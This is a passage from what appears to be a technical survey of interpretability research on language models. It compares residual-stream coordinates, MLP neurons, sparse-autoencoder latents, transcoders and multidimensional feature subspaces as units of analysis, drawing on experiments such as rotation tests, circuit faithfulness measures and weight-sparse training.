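Kaul and colleagues ran that experiment with an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation Q, calculates Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back with Qᵀ. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but calculates them along randomly rotated axes instead of the model's own.

The table shows their results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. RMSProp resembles Adam but averages only the squared gradients. SGD is plain gradient descent and needed eight times as many training steps.

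| Optimizer | Scales in the normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

With a single scale, OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no loss in performance. The result also held in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, where kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0 for all tokens after the first, and perplexity fell from 13.4 to 13.3.

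The last row shows that Adam is not the only cause of the outliers. When normalization used a separate scale for each coordinate, as is common in practice, the outliers returned even though the optimizer no longer favored the model's axes. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out normalization as the cause because removing its axis dependence while training with Adam changed little. The two results are compatible if either cause alone can produce outliers, because removing only one would then leave them in place.

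All the models in the table also have a modified attention function. Standard attention weights must add up to 1, and a head with nothing relevant to attend to usually puts its weight on the first token, which has the most extreme activations. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula, which lets a head attend to nothing. With OrthoAdam but without this change, the kurtosis was still 323. In longer training runs with 60 million parameters, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis from 78 to 11 for later tokens but only from 314 to 261 for the first token, which suggests that the first token also accounted for most of the 323. In a small Llama-type model, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on the kurtosis of the first token or later ones.

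The same coordinates are outliers whatever the text, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that these outliers are by-products of the optimizer and correspond to no feature of the input. Kurtosis can therefore show that a model's axes are special without showing that they carry meaning.

### The rotation test

To test whether a model's axes carry meaning, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared them with other models, human brain activity and linguistic properties. The same procedure tests two ways an axis could be meaningful. Independently trained systems may arrive at similar axes, or an axis may follow a property that people can name.

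They studied the residual streams of 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba models have no attention. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens. The test then has five steps:

1. Record the model's coordinates and the target variables for the same inputs. A target variable might be a coordinate in another model or a grammaticality label.
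2. On one part of the inputs, find the coordinate that correlates most strongly with each target variable, whether positively or negatively.
3. Keep these pairs and calculate their correlations on inputs that played no part in the matching. The average is the alignment score.
4. Rotate the model's activations at random and repeat the matching and scoring. de Varda and colleagues averaged over ten rotations.
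5. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and calculate its score on the held-out inputs too.

A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so a difference between the original and rotated scores can only come from the axes. The random rotations also show how well the best of several hundred axes would do by chance. The model's own axes would be arbitrary if they scored no better than random ones, while de Varda and colleagues would call them fully canonical if they scored as well as the best rotation.

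The comparison between models used 627 sentences and matched Pythia-160M with each of the others, including a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The average difference was 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and all 12 pairs scored higher in the original axes. The two Pythia models scored higher than average, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount.

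For the comparison with brains, nine people had read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Rotation lowered the score by 17% in one experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by 27% in the other, from 0.071 to 0.052. All 12 models did worse in both. The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. De Varda and colleagues selected the most reliable voxels without reference to the models, but even these had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 between two readings of the same sentences.

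The linguistic properties covered word endings, grammar and word meaning. The models' inputs included made-up words with correct and incorrect endings, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" alongside "caterpillars, and other gems". They also included 13,372 words that people had rated for six kinds of perception, such as sight and touch, and for three aspects of emotion, such as pleasantness.

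| Property | Original score minus random score | Models in which the original axes did better | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The original axes scored higher than random ones on average for every property, but far below the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical". The best rotation was almost certain to score higher than the original axes, because the search started from them and kept whichever version did best on separate validation data. The size of the gap is therefore more informative. It was large for the linguistic properties and for other models, but smaller for brain activity. With all language-related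 voxels included, the scores in one experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the original ones and 0.057 for the best rotation, so the original axes were about a third of the way from random to best.

When de Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to all the linguistic tasks together, no score changed by more than 0.015. A need for separate rotations therefore does not explain the gap. One set of axes could have matched all of these properties well, but training did not produce it.

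The advantage of the original axes is very small in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.27 means that two coordinates share 7.3% of their variance, and a correlation of 0.25 means they share 6.3%. A residual coordinate can be expected to follow a linguistic property only slightly better than a random mixture of all coordinates would. Comparisons with unrotated coordinates, such as Huang and Hahn's for NDM, therefore use a slightly stronger baseline than random axes. The result does not apply to circuits of MLP neurons, which have privileged axes by construction.

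Coordinates with unusually large values could distort the test. A random rotation mixes them into every axis, so the rotated axes could match worse even if the ordinary coordinates carried no meaning. De Varda and colleagues standardized the data and left out the first token of each sentence after finding that its huge activations inflated the results. Repeating the test without the outlier coordinates would show more directly how much of the original axes' advantage comes from the ordinary ones.

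Two further results suggest that the advantage is real. When de Varda and colleagues predicted a linguistic property from all coordinates at once, most of the weight fell on fewer coordinates in the original axes than in rotated ones, in every model. The advantage also grew during training, from 0.003 (indistinguishable from zero) to 0.014 in pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, mostly after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

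That growth is consistent with a suggestion from De Varda and colleagues that the Adam optimizer may lead a few MLP neurons to supply most of the input to some residual coordinates. Those coordinates would then respond to the same things as the neurons. The team did not test this explanation or train models with other optimizers.

### Different frames, similar read-outs

If the model's own axes match meaningful properties so poorly, an analyst may want other reference directions, such as the final layer's read-out directions. The final layer has one read-out vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the normalized residual stream is the token's score. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured how the rest of a model's computation relates to these directions.

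Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small that differed only in their random seed, and reported results from the five that reached usable quality. He measured how closely the attention and MLP outputs in each layer pointed toward the model's prediction. He converted each output into token scores, as if it were the final residual stream, and took the angle between those scores and the model's actual final scores. The angle for attention was between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. The angle for the MLPs was about 85 degrees through most of the model and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

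Angles near 90 degrees alone are weak evidence, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Oskin therefore tested whether the angle matters by rotating the vectors that attention combines across tokens 10 degrees toward the read-out directions. This increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he applied the same rotations but stopped attention from combining vectors from different tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05.

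Oskin concludes that keeping these vectors away from the read-out directions stops attention from mixing the predictions at different positions. The ratio fell from 84 at 20 degrees to 16 at 40 degrees, where even a random rotation does serious damage. The explanation covers only attention. MLPs do not mix tokens, yet their outputs are just as far from the read-out directions in most layers. He says MLPs write there because the information they read and add to is already there.

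He then compared two of the models. He aligned their residual streams using their read-out directions, which agreed well (R² = 0.81), and measured the angle between the sets of directions, or frames, in which they represented intermediate concepts. The frames were on average 89.7 degrees apart, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements within one model. On this measure, the two models had learned similar read-outs but unrelated frames.

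Oskin also showed that a model can be trained to use axes chosen in advance. He drew a random set of axes before training and added a penalty for correlations between a layer's activations along different axes in the set. Seven of eight models trained successfully, and correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker in the chosen axes than in comparison axes. The chosen axes had little effect on what the models could do. Scores on two language tests stayed in the normal range, although perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

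The coordinates were still not entirely interchangeable. In other runs, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the model. Some rotations only swapped coordinates and flipped their signs, while others mixed all the coordinates together. Rescaling and shifting individual coordinates, as normalization does, could almost undo the swaps, with a relative error of 0.05, but left an error of 0.34 for the full mixtures. Models with either kind of rotation reached the same quality but trained more smoothly with the swaps. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that normalization can tie a model to its coordinates.

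The main weakness is how limited the evidence is. Oskin used one small architecture and one training corpus, four of his nine standard models failed, and the comparison between frames uses only a single pair.

### Ordering the stream by the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used read-out directions in 18 much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, he took the read-out direction of the token that the model was about to predict and divided the activation into four perpendicular parts:

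h = P + D + S + F.

P is the component along the predicted token's direction. Guda removed it, applied PCA to the remainders from all prompts, and assigned the few directions of greatest variance to D. He did the same with what was left to get S. F is the remaining thousands of dimensions.

He measured the effective number of dimensions by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Ten components with equal variance give 10, and a single dominant component gives a value near 1. In the ten instruction-tuned models, D had about four effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers, and S had about ten. Neither figure rose with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On open-ended prompts, D averaged 13.6 effective dimensions, so the number depends on the prompts as well as the model.

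The method makes D, S and F all perpendicular to the predicted token's direction. They are ordered by how much they vary between prompts after the prediction is removed, so Guda's description of the sequence from D to F as increasing distance from the prediction could mislead.

He also found that the prediction direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, and took this as a sign that models keep the two apart. But a similar angle would arise by chance, since a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, for example, is about 87 degrees from a 12-dimensional subspace.

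A control experiment gives better evidence for the role of the prediction. Guda measured how tightly each part clusters similar prompts by comparing the distance between near neighbors with the average distance between all prompts. Clustering was strongest in D and weakest in F. When he instead ordered the directions by total variance, without first removing the prediction, this contrast was weaker in all ten models on all three sets of prompts. It fell to 80% of its original strength on the most uniform prompts and 46% on the most varied. But the control also divided the space differently, so it does not isolate the effect of the prediction direction. Guda did not test random directions or the direction of the second most likely token, either of which might have given the same order.

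To see what the parts do, he applied a fixed random rotation within one part, about 70% of the way through the model's layers, while the model generated text. "Upper F" below means the 33 to 51 directions of greatest variance in F.

| Rotated part | Average index of the first changed token | Prompts that changed at the first token | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
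| D | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Upper F | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace changed the kind of response, for example from a story to writing advice, in only 1.5% of outputs. But a random subspace contains much less variance than D, so rotating it disturbs the activation less. D may have a large effect because of its variance rather than its relation to the predicted token.

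F also affects the output, although it contributes nothing directly to the score of the predicted token. When Guda replaced F with its value from one token earlier, the output of all ten models changed within two tokens on every prompt. Rotating the directions in which F changes most from token to token produced broken or incoherent text in 92.3% of cases. An analyst who studied only the directions near the prediction would therefore miss activity that the model depends on.

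### Whether the findings conflict

Oskin found unrelated frames in different models, while de Varda and colleagues found axes that recur. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies matched coordinates differently. Suppose that a coordinate responding to negation is number 12 in one model and number 500 in another. De Varda and colleagues would pair the two because they correlate. Oskin aligned whole spaces by their read-out directions, so the two coordinates would count as similar only if that alignment happened to bring them together.

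The sizes of the effects are also compatible. Even the two Pythia models with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.30 between matched coordinates, which is 9% of the variance, and most of that remained after a random rotation. A single average angle from one pair of models could easily miss such a small excess over chance. The findings would conflict only if Oskin's result meant that no coordinate responds to similar things in different models. He did not test that, but one could by running the rotation test on his five usable models.

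Guda's results do not contradict either study, because his reference direction changes with every predicted token and so does not test whether fixed coordinates are special. He and Oskin both found that most of the computation lies away from the read-out directions, although their angles measure different things.

A residual coordinate is a poor default unit to label. Its label should predict its activity better than comparable labels do for randomly rotated axes, and the label needs a new check before it is applied to a model trained with another seed. Read-out directions are easier to compare between models because each belongs to a known token, but explaining most of the residual stream's activity still requires other units.

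## Choosing between neurons and learned directions

Residual stream coordinates are poor units of analysis, but MLP neurons remain serious candidates because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The main alternative is a dictionary of learned directions, usually the latents of an SAE. Early evidence for learned directions came mostly from ratings of how well people or language models could explain single units. Newer studies count how many units it takes to reproduce a behavior, and neurons do much better by this measure.

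### Rating units one at a time

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with learned directions in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of those neurons, so both kinds of unit came from the same site in the model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

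One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated units without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. Examining only a polysemantic neuron's strongest activations can miss its other features, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units, giving each up to 14 points based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

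Automated tests gave the same result. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens each unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues left out 460 latents (11% of the dictionary) that never or almost never activated, too few to explain a gap of 12 points. A more important limitation is that the SAE did not capture everything the neurons did. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction lost 21% of the MLP's contribution to prediction.

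*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024; posted to arXiv in May 2026) repeated the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 of each and predict their activations. Latents did clearly better in both tests, although the paper shows the automated scores only in a chart.

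They also checked whether the latents duplicated neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3. However, this SAE read the residual stream in the middle of the model, while the neurons were in the MLPs. The comparison therefore shows that residual latents are easier to explain than neurons, but not how much of the difference comes from using the residual stream instead of the MLPs.

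### Counting the units a task needs

Arora and colleagues measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" higher than "has". They paired each sentence with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each of four sentence types, they chose units using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. Their measure, m, is the correct verb form's score minus the wrong form's score.

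A circuit C is the set of units that the experimenter leaves alone. Every other candidate unit gets its average activation over a dataset. Write m(C) for the result, m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) for the model with all candidate units ablated, and m(C̄) for the model with only the circuit ablated. With each m averaged over the test sentences, the two scores are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

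completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behavior a circuit reproduces alone, and completeness measures how much remains when the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the correct verb outscores the incorrect one by 4.5 in the intact model and by 0.5 in the fully ablated one. If the margin is 4.3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.3 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.95. If the margin is 0.9 without the circuit, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. Completeness matters because a model may have spare units that do the same job, in which case a faithful circuit could still miss half of the mechanism.

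Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so the team ranked units by an estimate of their effect on m and kept the highest-ranked ones. The usual estimate, integrated gradients, takes the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences of a pair and multiplies it by the average gradient of m between those two activations. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. An alternative called RelP takes one pass:

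RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v.

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the unit's activations on the two sentences. The gradient comes from a simplified version of the model that gives the same output on x but treats the attention weights, the normalization divisor and part of the SiLU function as constants.

Only the gated MLPs then remain nonlinear. If r is the MLP's input, a neuron's activation has the form s(g·r)(w·r), where s is constant. Doubling r quadruples this product, so multiplying its gradient by r gives twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient here so that the scores still add up to the right total. The team used the simplified model only for ranking and calculated faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

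With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits had earlier seemed large partly because they were measured on MLP outputs instead of MLP neurons, and partly because poor ranking filled them with units that hardly matter.

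Circuits built from neurons were also much smaller than those built from the other options when the team ranked units without using the partner sentences. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons did about as well as SAE latents. But the SAEs in these comparisons were applied to MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream, not to the hidden activations on which Bricken and colleagues had trained theirs. The team also left attention intact while ablating neurons, so the 200 neurons account for only the MLPs' part in agreement.

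A small set of neurons can still be connected in complicated ways. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections between them to reach 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether neurons can reveal the steps in a model's reasoning, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. They kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, not counting a few always-active ones they excluded by hand.

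A language model had already written descriptions of all the neurons. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work with learned features had found the same six categories in a different model.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

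Steering shows that these groups influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons would produce it without the other 234, which nobody has explained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group and describe neurons.

Their experiments on addition show how far descriptions can miss a neuron's function. Across 10,000 problems, they looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depends on the last digit of the sum. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random problem with the chosen digit gets a higher value than a random problem without it. Chance is 0.5, and values near 0 or 1 mean good separation. For every digit, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a control, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division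 by 3, 7 or 9, which decimal addition does not require, and found values only between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet one neuron that tracked sums ending in 7 had a description about years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines.

### Why neurons can fail one test and pass the other

The raters looked at random neurons, whereas a circuit contains the few neurons that matter most for a task. A median rating of 0 means at least half of the neurons were unreadable. If the same were true of Llama 3.1 8B, almost 230,000 neurons could still be readable, far more than any of these circuits contains.

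A neuron can also be useful in a circuit without being interpretable across all inputs. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural nouns and chemical formulas. In sentences about secretaries and cars, which contain no chemical formulas, it reliably detects plurals. A subject-verb agreement circuit could therefore be small even if every neuron in it were polysemantic.

The models differ too. A one-layer model with 512 neurons has far fewer neurons for representing its features than Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 in each of 32 layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may hold more features while remaining sparse, but they did not test this.

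Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, directly tested how the range of activations sampled affects the comparison between neurons and transcoders. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input and can replace the MLP. A language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This agrees with the low ratings of 2023, since Jermyn had also sampled the whole range.

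### What learned dictionaries add to neurons

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already reported that neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks if weak activations are ignored. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise kept only the most active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128. They also counted a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, because they arise from different input directions and push the output in opposite directions.

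| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions when the units replace the MLP | Neurons, after a trained correction |
| Detecting 113 properties of text with one unit each | Neurons |
| Finding a unit specific to a two-word phrase | Transcoders |

The neurons' advantage in the second row may come partly from extra training. On their own, the selected neurons preserved the original predictions poorly. They outperformed the transcoders only after the researchers trained a linear map on the neurons' combined output, partly to match those predictions. The transcoders received no such correction.

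The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of test can give neurons a high score for a concept they do not represent. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUROC of 0.877 and the best transcoder latent 0.849. Neurons did better on 70 of the 113 tasks and transcoder latents on 18. In a similar test on 1,500 phrases such as "social security", neurons averaged 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that most activated each chosen unit, it contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and almost never for the neurons. A neuron can separate the test examples by responding to something that merely accompanies the phrase.

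They then compared the weights of 13 public transcoders with those of the original neurons and found that many latents were close copies. They counted a latent as a copy if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, copies made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of all latent activations. In Gemma 3 1B, copies made up only 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of activations.

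This is compatible with the finding that 82% of the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely matching neuron. Templeton and colleagues counted latents, regardless of how often each was active. Most transcoder latents have no matching neuron either, but the ones that copy neurons are active much more often. A residual SAE also takes the combined output of many layers as input, so it is less likely to reproduce the neurons of any one layer.

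The copies were also more reproducible than the rest of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million latents, that differed only in their random seed. Only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other run, and almost half of those were copies of neurons. They also compared how a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.3 whether the transcoder used all its latents or only the copies, but about 0.05 when it used only the others. Most of the other latents therefore seem to be of little use for understanding how the MLP computes its output, although even the copies don't match the MLP closely.

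Some of the other latents are still useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none is specific to red. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that recombining neurons can resolve real polysemanticity.

### Groups of neurons that work together

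Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such combinations directly. They put a layer's hidden activations into a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, expressed as a set of neuron weights, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Each column of Y gives each feature's strength on one token. Strengths cannot be negative, so the method can add features but not subtract them, which tends to produce recognizable parts. Y also shows directly which tokens each feature came from. Multiplying a feature by the MLP's output weights gives its direction in the residual stream.

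To test the features, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each one, then write five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. The test is easy to pass, but small SAEs trained on the same data did worse, and publicly available SAEs did about as well as these features.

The advantage was clearer in steering. The team amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Neuron groups beat SAE latents in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labeled examples. In later layers, however, the descriptions came from the tokens that a feature promotes, so amplifying the feature was likely to produce text that fitted its description. This raises the scores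 of all the methods but affects their ranking less.

In an experiment on GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Someone who labels neurons one at a time could find "day of the week" in the core but would need the whole group to find "Thursday".

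The main limitation is that Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 features per layer, while public SAEs have tens of thousands or more. Nobody knows yet whether neuron groups remain as clear when there are that many.

### Training models to have readable units

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues tried letting very few neurons be active at once, but abandoned the approach because even neurons that were usually active alone were polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it detects "A or B", the model always has to guess between two tokens, for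 a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates. The sparsity also makes the residual coordinates special, because rotating them would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

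They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss while holding everything else at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Ablating the circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

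One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

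Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the explanation correctly predicted a new failure, it has better support than a plausible label would give it.

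Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because these looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Circuits for harder tasks still contained polysemantic units. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect them to match the most capable models. As a possible way around this, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model strongly changed the ordinary model's prediction, but a second example worked less well.

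*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from units to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### What favors each choice at each site

For MLP hidden activations, neurons are a sensible first choice in the middle and late layers. They are part of the model, so they need no extra training and are the same units for everyone who studies it. The case for neurons is weaker in early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found few copies of neurons among transcoder latents and where single neurons failed to represent two-word phrases. Learned latents are also preferable for narrow concepts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical latent that copied a neuron was active only about a third as often as the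 neuron, so it picks out a narrower set of inputs. Groups of neurons are worth trying when several neurons respond to related things, such as the days of the week.

**MLP outputs.** Individual output coordinates are a poor choice because their circuits are much larger. An analyst can instead use the hidden neurons one step earlier or train an SAE on the outputs.

Neurons write to the residual stream but are not units of it, so the choice there is between coordinates and learned directions. Templeton and colleagues found no strong correlation between their latents and any residual coordinate, so labeling coordinates would not have revealed the same features. They chose the residual stream partly because a feature may be spread over the MLPs of several layers, and the stream combines those contributions.

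The drawback of learned directions, at any site, is that they depend on how the analyst trains the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues increased the size of their SAE from 512 to 4,096 latents, one latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) became three, and at 16,384 there were many more. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs contain some latents similar to those in smaller ones and others that the smaller ones lack. It recommends training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

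## Splitting the residual stream into subspaces and reading them

An SAE dictionary of any size lists individual directions. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, fit this format badly because their values belong together. A subspace of two or more dimensions may represent them better. Most researchers have looked for such subspaces one concept at a time, but Huang and Hahn try to divide the whole residual stream into them.

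### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines statistically when a feature needs more than one dimension. If each relevant input corresponds to a point in a plane, the feature is separable when some rotation of the plane makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is a mixture when some of the points lie on a line and the rest lie off it, as when every breed of dog has its own direction. A feature that is neither is irreducible.

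Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. For separability they use

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the two coordinates and the minimum covers all rotations. I is their mutual information, which is zero if the coordinates are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. For mixtures, they look for the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. An irreducible feature has a high S and no band with a large share.

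They searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar output directions. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a score that combines the two measures. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

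Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. To test whether the circles matter for this, Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carries the information about which day the problem starts from.

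A model can represent days or months in a circle without adding by moving around it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum have periods that suit decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12.

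### Where the order comes from

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order of the days is the interesting part of the finding. Superposition explains why seven features might share a plane, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A list of the features would omit this arrangement, even if every label were perfect. If someone rebuilt the activations from that list and placed each feature arbitrarily, the resulting space would be less useful to the model.

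Prieto and colleagues found one source of the months' order in the text. January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August. A small autoencoder trained on such word occurrences arranged the months in a circle, and so did PCA on the same data. When the autoencoder had more dimensions, it gave each month a nearly perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared. This weakens the argument that order lies outside superposition, because Apollo Research already allows for correlations between features.

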